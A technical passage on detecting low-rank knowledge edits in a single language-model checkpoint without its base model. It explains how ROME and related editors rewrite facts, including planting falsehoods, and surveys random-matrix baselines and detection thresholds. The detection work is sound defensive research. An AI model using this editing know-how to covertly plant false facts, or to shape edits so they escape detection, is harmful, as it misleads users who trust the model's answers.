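# Detecting low-rank edits in a single model checkpoint without its base model

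## The edit and the question it poses

A large language model stores what it has learned in its weights, tables of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers questions. A checkpoint is the file or files that hold these weights. Anyone can download the checkpoint of an open model, change some of the numbers and publish the result under a new name. In the early 2020s researchers developed methods called knowledge editors, which change the weights to alter one fact at a time. An edited model gives a new answer to one question and otherwise behaves much as before. The same procedure can replace the name of a head of government who has left office or plant a falsehood.

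Anyone who has the original weights, the base model, can find a low-rank edit by subtracting them from the edited checkpoint's weights. A base-free test uses only the checkpoint, so it must judge from those weights alone whether anybody has edited them. What the test has to find depends on which matrix the editors change and on the shape of the change.

### The MLP output matrix and its singular values

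A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, is a stack of blocks. The model keeps a vector, the hidden state, for each token of text (a word or a piece of one). Every block adds to this vector the outputs of attention, which moves information between tokens, and of a small two-layer network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The MLP's first matrix, followed by a non-linear function, turns the hidden state into a longer vector k of neuron activations. Its second matrix, the MLP output matrix W, maps k back to the size of the hidden state, and the MLP adds the product Wk to the hidden state.

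Knowledge editors treat this second step as a memory. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) regard k as a key that represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and Wk as the value the memory returns, a vector that carries the subject's properties. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on factual prompts, corrupted the subject with noise, and then restored internal states to see which ones recovered the right answer. MLPs in the middle layers had a large effect at the last token of the subject's name.

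Throughout, W has one row for each coordinate of the hidden state and one column for each neuron. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the dimensions in this order. Software libraries differ in which way round they store this matrix, and Meng and colleagues put the neurons in the columns in their equations but in the rows in one passage of their appendix. Transposing the matrix swaps its rows and columns without changing its singular values, so anyone who runs a test that compares rows should check the storage order first.

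Singular values come from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each qᵢ is a unit vector of neuron activations, and each pᵢ is a unit hidden-state vector. The q's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the p's. The matrix maps qᵢ to σᵢpᵢ, so the singular value σᵢ is the gain for that input. The ordered list σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … is the matrix's spectrum, and the number of nonzero singular values is its rank. Each piece σᵢpᵢqᵢᵀ is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

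A tiny matrix, invented for illustration, shows the idea. It has two hidden-state coordinates and three neurons:

```
W = [ 1  0  2 ]
    [ 0  1  0 ]
```

Its two rows are already perpendicular, so their lengths are the singular values: √5 ≈ 2.24 and 1.

### How ROME rewrites one fact

Meng and colleagues' editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the MLP output matrix of a single layer and needs three inputs.

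The subject key k is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name. It varies a little with the words before it, so Meng and colleagues average it over short random prefixes (twenty in their implementation).

The target value v is the vector that the MLP should return for that key. Gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, finds a vector that makes the new answer probable when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A second term in the objective penalises any shift in how the model continues the phrase "[subject] is a", so that the model still describes a landmark as a landmark after an edit changes its city.

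The key covariance is C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys that the memory already handles. The full set of keys is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from the activations at 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The overall scale of C doesn't matter because it cancels in the formula below.

The edit is then a least-squares problem. Let V hold the values that belong to the old keys. ROME looks for the matrix W′ that keeps W′K as close as possible to V while satisfying W′k = v exactly. On the assumption that training left W at the unconstrained optimum, WC = VKᵀ. The extra condition brings in a column vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and the optimum becomes W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and multiplying by the inverse of C gives the update:

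W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Substituting W′ into W′k = v gives the expression for Λ. Its numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the memory returns before the edit, and its denominator is a scalar.

The change W′ − W is a column, Λ, times a row, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, so it has rank one unless v already equals Wk, in which case there is nothing to edit. Its one non-zero singular value, θ = ‖Λ‖·‖C⁻¹k‖, is the edit strength. For any other key x, the edit shifts the MLP's output by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀx, so the shift is always along Λ and only its size depends on x. C⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which ordinary keys are large, which keeps the shift small for most text.

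We can edit the matrix above by hand, again with invented numbers. Let k = (1, 2, 0) and v = (4, −1), and let C be diagonal with entries 1, 2, 1, so that the second neuron is the most active in ordinary text.

- The memory now returns Wk = (1, 2), so the gap is v − Wk = (3, −3).
- C⁻¹k = (1, 1, 0). The second neuron had twice the activation of the first in the key, and the covariance has cut it back to equal weight.
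- (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 1·1 + 1·2 = 3, so Λ = (1, −1).

```
change = [  1   1  0 ]        W′ = [  2  1  2 ]
         [ -1  -1  0 ]             [ -1  0  0 ]
```

As required, W′k = (4, −1). The second row of the change is minus the first, so the change has rank one, and the edit strength is √2·√2 = 2. A key that activates only the third neuron produces the same output as before. The singular values of W′ are about 3.08 and 0.73, and neither equals 2 because the edit has combined with the original weights.

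The method is quick and does little visible damage on real models. Meng and colleagues tested it in GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records from CounterFact, a collection of false statements they built for the purpose. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in essentially every case, and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, which the edit should leave alone, the correct answer was still more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before. One edit took about two seconds on a single graphics processor. A user who doesn't ask about the edited subject is unlikely to notice the edit.

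Other editing methods spread or shape the change differently. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which solves the least-squares problem for a whole batch of facts and divides the change about equally over several neighbouring layers (six in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J). AlphaEdit (Fang and colleagues) projects the change onto directions in which a large sample of keys to be preserved has almost no weight, so the old associations survive nearly untouched. MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), trains small auxiliary networks to turn the rank-one pieces of an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into new rank-one pieces, layer by layer. With MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the rank of the change in any one matrix cannot exceed the number of facts in the batch, so a single fact leaves a rank-one change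 but a batch of a thousand can leave one of much higher rank.

### Three situations

How hard it is to find an edit depends on what else the investigator holds.

If the base model is available, the problem is nearly trivial. The difference W′ − W is zero for every unedited matrix. For a ROME edit, it is a rank-one matrix in a single layer, which also reveals the directions Λ and C⁻¹k. In the worked example, subtraction recovers the change exactly.

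Often the investigator has only a relative of the suspect model, such as plain GPT-J when the suspect is a version of GPT-J trained further to follow instructions. Subtracting the relative's weights from the suspect's then gives the edit plus everything the further training changed, and the sum may not look like a rank-one matrix. The investigator can still make edits in the relative and train a detector on those known cases.

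In the third situation, the investigator has only the checkpoint. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao et al., 2025) defines this formally. The investigator can see the edited matrix and all the unaffected weights, but not the original matrix or any part of the edit (the subject, the relation, the old answer or the new answer). The paper's two main tasks, recovering the new answer and restoring the old one, assume that the model has been edited. Whether it has been edited at all is a prior question, which takes the form of a hypothesis test.

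The null hypothesis is that the matrix in the checkpoint came from training alone. The alternative is that it equals such a matrix plus a rank-one edit of strength θ. The test computes a number from the matrix and flags the matrix if that number passes a cut-off. A false positive is a flagged matrix that was not edited, and a miss is an edited matrix that was not flagged. Moving the cut-off makes one error less frequent and the other more frequent. For a given cut-off, the false-positive rate depends only on the number's distribution over unedited matrices, which serves as the baseline. The miss rate also depends on θ, so a claim that a test "detects edits" means little without the strength of the edits. A checkpoint also holds one MLP output matrix per layer, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, so the share of clean matrices that a test flags is a different quantity from the share of clean checkpoints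 in which it flags at least one.

Detection depends mostly on the baseline, for an algebraic reason. Any matrix, edited or not, is the sum of any chosen rank-one matrix of the same shape and a remainder, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether that remainder is the original matrix. Training could have produced the edited matrix W′ in the worked example, which has singular values of 3.08 and 0.73. Every matrix has a largest singular component, so finding one doesn't prove an edit, even though Youssef and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL matrices edited with ROME, this component nearly coincides with the edit. A base-free test can work only if unedited matrices are regular enough in some respect for an edit to break the pattern.

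The test also can't show why someone made an edit, because correcting an error and planting a lie use the same formula. A correct detection would show only that somebody had changed the matrix in this particular way.

### Whether a given fact was edited

A separate question, which also needs no base model, is whether the model learned a particular fact in training or an editor inserted it. Youssef et al. studied this in an earlier paper, *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), using the model's behaviour when prompted rather than its weights.

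They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four editors: ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, a relative of MEND for large batches. The facts came from CounterFact and from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. They attempted 1,000 edits in each combination and kept those that still worked when the prompt was rephrased. For each fact, they recorded the final-layer hidden state at the prompt's last token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They trained AdaBoost, which combines many simple decision trees, on these features from only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

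They scored the classifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged facts that were edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that it flagged). With both kinds of feature, F1 was 90.7% to 98.0% for ROME, 74.2% to 88.7% for MEMIT, 62.0% to 76.0% for MALMEN, and 53.6% to 81.4% for MEND. The same classifier trained on features from an unedited model did no better than chance, as expected. One cause of the gap between editors seems to be that ROME raises the probability of the edited answer well above what the model gives to facts it learned in training. The classifier also worked on related models. When they trained it on edits in plain GPT-2 XL and applied it to ROME edits in an instruction-tuned version, F1 on zsRE was 95%, against 96.6% when it was trained and tested on the same model.

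These are good results for the question asked, but the method requires a list of suspect facts. The classifier relies on hidden states and next-token distributions, which exist only for a particular prompt, and that prompt must name the right subject and relation. If an attacker has changed one fact about an obscure company, the classifier will find the edit only if that fact is on the list. Youssef and colleagues later called assuming such a list "highly impractical", and the earlier paper leaves the question of whether a model has been edited at all to future work.

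Checking a longer list of facts doesn't help much. For ROME edits in GPT-J on zsRE, the classifier had 98.6% precision and 97.4% recall. The coin-toss control had a precision of about 50%, which suggests that edited and unedited facts were equally common in the test. If so, the classifier flagged about 1.4% of the unedited facts. At that rate, a list of 10,000 facts containing one edited fact would produce about 140 false alarms and probably one correct detection. A test on the weights has far fewer candidates to check, since GPT-2 XL has 48 MLP output matrices whatever the edit was about.

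## What the singular values of an unedited matrix look like

### Why a matrix can't settle its own history

A checkpoint stores the final value of each weight but not how the weight reached that value. This limits what we can infer from a single MLP output matrix, whatever statistic we use.

1. A test on one matrix is a calculation on its entries, so two matrices with identical entries get identical results.
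2. Subtracting any rank-one matrix R from W′ leaves a possible original, so the arithmetic allows W′ endless edited histories as well as the one in which nobody touched it.
3. The entries favour an edited history only if matrices like W′ turn up more often after an edit than after training alone, and only a baseline can settle that.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model, and one of its MLP output matrices happens to be identical to a matrix that a second laboratory made by training a different model and running ROME on it. Any test of the matrix alone, however refined, that correctly flags the second laboratory's matrix will also wrongly flag the first laboratory's.

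The argument doesn't depend on such a coincidence, which will never happen with matrices of 67 million entries. An investigator would suspect an edit because training alone would rarely end at this matrix, and how rarely depends on the distribution p of trained matrices. The most powerful test compares p(W′) with the average of p(W′ − R) over the edits R that an editor might plausibly make (own derivation, from standard testing theory). An investigator who knows nothing about p can calculate neither quantity.

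The other layers in a checkpoint went through the same training, so a component added by an edit might look unusual beside them. This is extra evidence, but judging what is unusual still requires knowing how trained layers usually relate to one another.

An investigator can take the baseline from random-matrix theory, from the other layers of the same checkpoint, or from other models. Random-matrix theory gives exact numbers without any reference matrices, but a trained matrix is no longer random. The other layers share the suspect matrix's training data and settings, but there are only a few dozen of them and they differ with depth. Other models provide many more matrices, but their data, shapes and training settings differ.

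### The spectrum of a random matrix

Training starts from weight matrices filled with random numbers. The individual singular values of a large random matrix are unpredictable, but their overall distribution hardly varies from one matrix to the next. It follows the Marchenko-Pastur law, published in 1967. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko--Pastur Distribution* (2026) states the law for matrices whose entries are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero, variance σ² and a finite fourth moment.

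Let the matrix have m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and let both grow while their ratio stays fixed. In the form that Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, use, the density of singular values at ν is

P(ν) = (n/m) / (π s² ν) · √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)), with s = σ√n

between the two edges

ν₋ = s(1 − √(m/n)) and ν₊ = s(1 + √(m/n))

and zero elsewhere. The range between the edges is the bulk, and ν₊ is the bulk edge.

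Suppose a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix has entries with variance 1/16,384. Then σ is 1/128 and √n is 128, so s = σ√n = 1. The ratio m/n is 1/4, and its square root is 1/2, so the bulk runs from 0.5 to 1.5.

Each row has 16,384 entries of variance 1/16,384, so its length is very close to 1. If the rows were exactly perpendicular, every singular value would also be very close to 1. Two random rows are nearly perpendicular, with a dot product of about 1/128 in size, but across 4,096 rows these small overlaps can add up to roughly √4,096/128 = 1/2. Some combinations of rows reinforce one another, giving singular values up to about 1.5, and others partly cancel, giving values down to about 0.5.

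In a finite matrix the largest singular value doesn't fall exactly on the edge. The Tracy-Widom law describes how far it strays. For Gaussian entries, the largest squared singular value lies near σ²(√n + √m)² and fluctuates on a scale of

σ²(√n + √m)(1/√n + 1/√m)^(1/3)

In the worked case, the square of the largest singular value has a centre of 2.25 and a scale of about 0.0034, which corresponds to a scale of 0.0011 for the singular value itself. The largest singular value averages 1.4987 with a standard deviation of 0.0014, and it exceeds 1.5023 in about one random matrix in a hundred (own calculation). Martin and Mahoney (2019) note in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* that the edge is very sharp even for a single finite matrix.

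Against this baseline, a singular value of 1.51 would be overwhelming evidence of structure, but training also creates structure, so the value would not be evidence of an edit. An edit weaker than a certain strength, called the detection threshold, pushes no singular value past the edge.

With a real matrix, the investigator also has to estimate σ. Staats and colleagues use the variance of the matrix's entries. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, fit a modified Marchenko-Pastur law. They set the lower edge at the smallest observed singular value and adjust the upper edge and the variance to match the rest. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) also fits a Marchenko-Pastur curve and treats values inside it as noise and values outside it as signal. It notes that the curve is a good approximation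 only in some cases.

The choice of variance estimate matters because learned structure inflates the raw variance. If structure accounts for a fifth of a matrix's total squared weight, an edge computed from the raw variance is too high by a factor of 1/√0.8. In the worked case, this raises the estimated edge from 1.5 to 1.68, so a real outlier at 1.6 is mistaken for part of the bulk (own calculation).

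### Heavy tails and the missing edge

Trained matrices depart from the random law, and researchers have long disagreed about how. The best-known account is *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018), which treats a trained matrix as noise plus signal and describes six stages its spectrum can pass through as the signal grows. The spectrum starts out random-like. Some singular values then move past the edge of the bulk, and later a few clear spikes separate from the bulk, which stays intact. With more signal, the bulk decays and the spectrum becomes heavy-tailed. The last stage is a pathological collapse, in which one or a few huge values dominate.

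Two of their examples show how much unedited matrices can differ. The first is LeNet5, a small image classifier from 1998, which they retrained. The squared singular values of one of its layers, a 2,450 by 500 matrix, have a bulk that fits the Marchenko-Pastur curve very well, with an edge at about 3.5. Several spikes lie beyond the edge, the largest just under 25. After taking square roots, the largest singular value of this unedited matrix is about 2.7 times its bulk edge (own calculation). The second is AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. For a 4,096 by 1,000 layer, they could find no good fit and could not locate a bulk edge by inspection. They report that nearly every larger network they examined resembled AlexNet in this respect.

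They model such spectra with random matrices whose entries have a power-law tail, meaning that the chance of an entry larger than x falls like x^(−μ). The tail is a stand-in for strong correlations among the weights, and they stress that the weights themselves needn't have one. When μ is above 4, the Marchenko-Pastur bulk survives in the limit of infinite matrix size, although its edge is blurred at finite size. When μ is below 4, the squared singular values λ also follow a power law, with density falling like λ^(−α) and α = 1 + μ/2, and their table lists the bulk edge as "No edge". In their account, no singular-value threshold cleanly separates signal from noise in a strongly heavy-tailed matrix.

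Heavy tails would make a single outlying singular value unreliable evidence of an edit. In a random matrix with μ below 4, the largest singular values behave like the largest of many independent draws from a power law, so the top value exceeds the next by a factor of at least t with probability t^(−μ). A rule that flags any matrix whose top singular value is at least 1.5 times the second would therefore wrongly flag 30% of unedited matrices at μ = 3 and 44% at μ = 2 (own calculation). It would almost never flag an unedited Gaussian matrix, where the top two values differ by a fraction of a percent.

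Thamm and colleagues dispute the power law. They studied image networks, from small fully connected ones to AlexNet and VGG19. In every layer they tested, the gaps between neighbouring singular values after training were still compatible, at the 5% level, with the statistics shared by almost all random matrices. The singular vectors also looked random, except those belonging to the largest singular values. A true power law gives the same exponent wherever in the tail one measures it, but in most of their networks the estimate varied. A formal test rejected a power law in six of eight cases. They conclude that a fitted exponent is a rough description of a spectrum and not a real property of its tail.

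Thamm and colleagues, like Martin and Mahoney, found singular values larger than the random law allows. Martin and Mahoney interpret them as part of a continuous tail, while Thamm and colleagues interpret them as separate from a bulk that is still essentially random. If Thamm and colleagues are right, the bulk has an edge and a strong edit can produce singular values above it, although the matrix's natural outliers will also be there.

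Thamm and colleagues also show that training can change a matrix without visibly changing its spectrum. They trained a network in a way that moves its weights very little, and the spectrum of one layer stayed almost exactly Marchenko-Pastur. Resetting that layer to its initial weights lowered accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%, so training had stored something useful there, but the change was too small relative to the random part to show in the spectrum. They do find a low-rank piece in the difference between the trained and initial weights, but an investigator without the base model can't compute that difference.

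Later work has defended the heavy-tailed account. *SETOL* (2025) derives the tail exponent as a measure of layer quality from a simplified single-layer model of learning, which addresses the complaint that the theory rested on curve-fitting. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the effect of a matrix's shape on the measured exponent. Under the Marchenko-Pastur law alone, with s = 1, the squared singular values of a square matrix spread from 0 to 4, while those of a matrix four times as wide as it is tall spread from 0.25 to 2.25. The elongated matrix therefore looks less heavy-tailed simply because of its shape. The paper's method cuts each matrix into overlapping blocks of one fixed shape and pools the blocks' spectra before estimating the exponent. Hu, Goel and colleagues then used the exponents to decide how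 many weights to remove from each layer of LLaMA-7B. With 80% of the weights removed, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 79.4 using the corrected exponents and 96.0 using the uncorrected ones.

The pruning result shows that the exponent is useful for ranking layers, but not that the tail is a power law. Hu and colleagues call estimating power laws inherently difficult. For edit detection, the exponents of an MLP output matrix and a square attention matrix from the same model aren't comparable without a correction for shape.

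### Measured spectra in language models

The heavy-tail debate mostly concerned image networks. Language models have several kinds of weight matrix per block, which differ a good deal. Attention uses query, key and value matrices, which read from the hidden state, and an output matrix that writes back to it. The MLP's first matrix is the up-projection, and its output matrix is the down-projection. Newer models such as Llama add a gate matrix, whose result multiplies the neuron activations before the down-projection.

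Staats and colleagues examined all of these in BERT-base, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. Query matrices departed furthest from the random law in all three models, with many singular values above the edge. Attention output matrices stayed closest to it. Using Pythia's public training checkpoints, they found that the value matrix of block 20 had far more outliers at the end of training than about a third of the way through.

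The spectrum of the MLP output matrix differs between models. In block 10 of Pythia, it has outliers both above and below the bulk. In block 10 of Llama, the up-projection and gate matrices show departures from the bulk, but Staats and colleagues found almost none in the output matrix. They suspect that its position after the gate makes some of its weights redundant. If the Llama pattern is general, the matrix that knowledge editors usually target has relatively few outliers in a gated model, and an edit there would be harder to mistake for natural structure. The evidence for this pattern comes from a few blocks of one model, mostly as plots.

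*AlphaDecay* (2025) gives some support from a related model, LLaMA-2-13B. It plots the normalised spectra of seven matrix types across all 40 layers. The query and key matrices concentrate much of their strength in a few leading components, while all three MLP types, including the output matrix, spread it more evenly.

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, count outlier singular values in 11 models, but only in the attention matrices. They estimate the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the longer side of the matrix divided by the shorter one, and count every squared singular value above the resulting Marchenko-Pastur edge as an outlier. In LLaMA-2-7B, this gives an average of 1,519 outliers per query matrix and 1,393 per attention output matrix, out of 4,096 singular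 values each.

A third of the singular values is an implausible number of outliers, and the rule seems to be the cause. Suppose the edge is the usual one, variance times (1 + √γ)². For a purely random square matrix whose squared singular values have a mean of 1, their median is about 0.65. Halving the median gives a variance of 0.33 and an edge of 1.3, but the true edge is 4. About 31% of the singular values of a pure noise matrix, or roughly 1,290 out of 4,096, then count as outliers, and they hold 72% of the sum of squared singular values (own calculation). The reported outliers in LLaMA-2-7B hold 79% to 88%. Most of the count is therefore what noise would produce, and the learned part is the excess of roughly 100 to 200.

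Matrix shape and the rule for counting outliers also explain most of a fall that Dewage and colleagues report as a main finding and interpret as a different spectral regime. The number of value outliers falls from 1,392 in LLaMA-2-7B to 219 in LLaMA-3-8B. Models such as LLaMA-3-8B share key and value matrices between attention heads, which makes these matrices shorter. Under the same assumption about the edge, a random matrix of the LLaMA-3 shape, 1,024 by 4,096, would have about 137 outliers, against 1,290 for the square one (own calculation).

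Dewage and colleagues describe their threshold as an approximate diagnostic, and their deletion experiments support that caution by showing that the bulk of a trained attention matrix isn't noise that a model can do without. In LLaMA-3-8B, deleting just 7,013 value-matrix components from below the threshold cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 66.0% to 25.4%. In Mistral-7B, setting all 112,458 outliers to zero cut accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, from 81.4% to 25.6%, which is about chance.

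*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Shihab, Akhter and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that unedited models rely on the top singular components of their MLP matrices. Shihab and colleagues deleted the top 1% of singular directions, about 41 per matrix, from the up, gate and down projections of selected layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell by 17.2 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 15.6 on MMLU. With matched random matrices as a control, it fell by 2.6 and 1.5 points. Large singular values in these matrices therefore matter to the model's performance even when nobody has edited it. The result doesn't isolate the output matrix or describe a typical layer, because Shihab and colleagues cut all three MLP matrices together and chose the layers partly for their concentrated spectra.

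| Study | Language models | Matrices | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staats and colleagues | BERT-base, Pythia-410M, Llama-3.1-8B | Attention and MLP, output matrix shown separately | Departures from the Marchenko-Pastur law |
| *AlphaDecay* | LLaMA-2-13B | Attention and MLP, output matrix shown separately | Shape of the normalised spectrum |
| Shihab and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Phi-3-Mini | Attention and MLP, the three MLP matrices together | Damage from deleting the top 1% of directions |
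| Dewage and colleagues | 11 models, from BERT-base to LLaMA-3-8B | Attention only | Outlier counts and shares of squared strength |

None of these spectra come from GPT-2 XL or GPT-J, the models used for most of the editing results. None of the studies reports how many natural outliers MLP output matrices have, so an investigator who needs that number would have to measure it.

### Rank-one components that training produces

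There is a simple reason to expect some. When the MLP output for one token is y = Wk, the gradient of the training loss with respect to W is gkᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to y. That is a column times a row, so each token contributes a rank-one update of the same general form as a ROME edit. Over a batch of tokens t the updates add up:

Σ gₜkₜᵀ = (Σ gₜ) k̄ᵀ + Σ gₜ(kₜ − k̄)ᵀ

where k̄ is the average key. If many tokens push the output in a similar direction, the first term is a single large rank-one update along the average key, and it can recur batch after batch (own derivation). Nothing guarantees that this accumulates into an outlier, but it is the kind of process that could.

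Controlled experiments show that training sometimes produces outlying singular values without any later edit. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) trained networks under different settings and found that the final spectrum could be unchanged from the random start, have a bulk with a single spike, or have heavy tails. The single spike appeared at large learning rates. In another run, where the target depended on five directions of the input, the trained matrix had five outliers above a heavy-tailed bulk. Neither spikes nor heavy tails require random variation between training batches. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) summarises experiments by Kothapalli and colleagues in which large steps on the full training set produced first a spike and later a heavy tail.

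A strong ROME edit to a random-looking matrix would also leave a bulk with one spike, so a lone spike does not prove that a matrix was edited. These experiments used small, idealised networks and don't show how often a large language model ends up with one dominant component.

Unusually long rows may also create outliers. A matrix's largest singular value is at least the length of its longest row, so a row much longer than the others produces an outlier whose column vector points almost entirely at one hidden-state coordinate. Dewage and colleagues searched attention output matrices, which write to the same hidden state as MLP output matrices, for rows whose length exceeds the mean by four standard deviations. The same coordinates recurred across layers: 3840 in all 32 layers of LLaMA-1-7B, 1512 in all 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B, and 588 in all 12 layers of RoBERTa-base. A row can pass this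 threshold without being long enough to create an outlier. In the random matrix of the worked case, the standard deviation of row length is only about half a percent of the mean, so a row 2% longer than average would pass, but that is far too little to force a singular value past 1.5 (own calculation).

The repeated coordinates resemble massive activations, which are well documented in transformers. In many models, a few hidden-state coordinates take values far larger than the rest at particular tokens, such as the first token of a text. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that these activations can appear right after the first layer, stay roughly constant through the middle of the network and fade in the last few layers. Setting them to zero badly damages a model, but fixing them at their average value has little effect.

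Massive activations produce a dominant singular value in the matrix of hidden states, whose rows are tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that this matrix is close to rank one when one token's hidden state is far longer than all the others combined. This result doesn't directly imply anything about the weights. The value the MLP writes to coordinate i is the dot product of row i of W with the key k, so its size is at most the length of the row times the length of k. A huge value therefore needs a long row, a large key, or both (own derivation). If the key is large enough, the weight matrix can look ordinary. An investigator who finds an outlier in an early layer should at least check whether its column vector points at one of the model's massive-activation coordinates, because a naturally long row would explain the outlier.

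Comparing a weight matrix's right singular vectors with the activations that feed it may also help tell natural outliers from inserted ones. Staats and colleagues found that the vectors of outliers usually matched one of the activations' principal directions closely, while vectors from the bulk did not. The row vector of a ROME edit, C⁻¹k, has reduced weight in the strongest of these directions, so an outlier that lines up with them is more likely to come from training than from ROME. This check needs only the suspect checkpoint and some ordinary text. It is weak evidence, though, because Staats and colleagues counted a match with any principal direction, including minor ones that an edit's row vector might also match.

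A single very large weight can also produce an outlier, because it acts as a rank-one spike. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that these outliers can remain visible even after the matrix's entries are shuffled at random.

### Other layers and other models as the baseline

Since training produces its own outliers, a theoretical random matrix is a poor baseline for a trained one. The obvious alternative is to compare the suspect matrix with the corresponding matrices in other layers of the same checkpoint. These have the same shape and were trained on the same data, with the same optimiser and for the same number of steps. Staats and colleagues also found that each matrix type behaves in broadly the same way across the blocks of a model.

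Layers of the same model resemble each other only broadly. In Pythia, the value matrices in block 20 had many more large singular values than those in block 2. The MLP output matrix in block 10 had small singular values whose vectors matched activation directions, and the one in block 15 did not. Dewage and colleagues report the opposite trend for attention matrices, where the share of strength in outliers declines from early layers to late ones. The two groups used different models and thresholds, and the faulty edge in the count may be part of the explanation. A test that compares layer 17 with all the others has to allow for a trend with depth, and the literature does not establish its direction.

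The number of layers also limits the strength of the evidence. Even if the 48 MLP output matrices of GPT-2 XL were interchangeable, a given unedited matrix would have the most extreme value of any statistic with probability 1/48, about 2% (own calculation). Ranking the matrices by a statistic can't give stronger evidence than that against a single matrix without assuming a shape for the distribution. A MEMIT edit also changes neighbouring layers, which are the ones an investigator would want to use for comparison.

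Other models can supply more matrices for comparison, but their spectra depend on training choices unrelated to editing. Martin and Mahoney moved the fully connected layers of a small image network from random-like to heavy-tailed just by reducing the batch size from 500 to 2. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) replaced the usual normalisation step in language models with a simple bounded function and fitted a power-law exponent to each layer, counting a layer as heavy-tailed if the exponent was below 6. At the largest of five model sizes, trained on 118 million tokens, the replacement raised the share of heavy-tailed layers from 63.6% to 92.2%. The altered model's validation loss was also 27.9% worse, which is evidence against treating heavy tails as a sign of quality. An investigator who calibrated a test on the conventional models would wrongly find the altered ones suspicious.

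The best outside baseline is probably a close relative of the suspect, with the same architecture and pretraining. Further training of the relative matters only if it moves the part of the spectrum that the test uses. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on a set of yes/no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values barely reduced accuracy if they did it before fine-tuning, but reduced it a lot if they did it afterwards. They infer that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values. If so, the top of the spectrum, where a strong edit would appear, should stay comparable between relatives. However, they did not measure how far the large singular values had moved.

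## How strong a rank-one edit must be to stand out

As the small ROME example showed, an edit of strength θ doesn't simply add a singular value of size θ to a matrix's spectrum. In a large random matrix, if the edit's directions are unrelated to the matrix, the edit's strength and the matrix's shape determine the largest singular value after the edit. An edit below a certain strength leaves that value unchanged.

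### The threshold in a random matrix

The effect first came up in statistics. In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005), Baik, Ben Arous and Péché considered M samples of N variables, where all but a few directions in the data have variance 1. In the simplest case, one hidden direction has a larger variance ℓ. They asked how large ℓ must be before the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix separates from the rest. Dividing the data table by √M and squaring its singular values gives these eigenvalues, so an eigenvalue that separates corresponds to an outlying singular value.

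For complex-valued Gaussian data with M samples of N variables, Baik and colleagues proved that the critical variance is 1 + 1/γ, where γ² = M/N. They conjectured the same critical value for real data. If the hidden variance ℓ is at or below that value, the largest eigenvalue stays at the bulk edge, (1 + 1/γ)². Above it, the eigenvalue moves out to ℓ(1 + γ⁻²/(ℓ − 1)). With four times as many samples as variables, for example, the critical variance is 1.5 and the edge is 2.25. A hidden variance of 1.4 then leaves the largest eigenvalue at the edge, while a variance of 2 moves it to 2.5.

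Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, treated the version that matches knowledge editing, a random rectangular matrix plus a low-rank one. Let W have m rows and n columns, with entries of variance 1/n, and let c = m/n be at most 1. Write the edit as θabᵀ, where a is a unit vector of hidden-state coordinates and b a unit vector of neuron activations. For ROME, a is the direction of Λ and b is the direction of C⁻¹k. As the matrix grows, the largest singular value of W′ = W + θabᵀ tends to

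√((1 + θ²)(c + θ²)) / θ if θ is greater than c^(1/4)

and to the bulk edge, 1 + √c, otherwise. The detection threshold is therefore c^(1/4).

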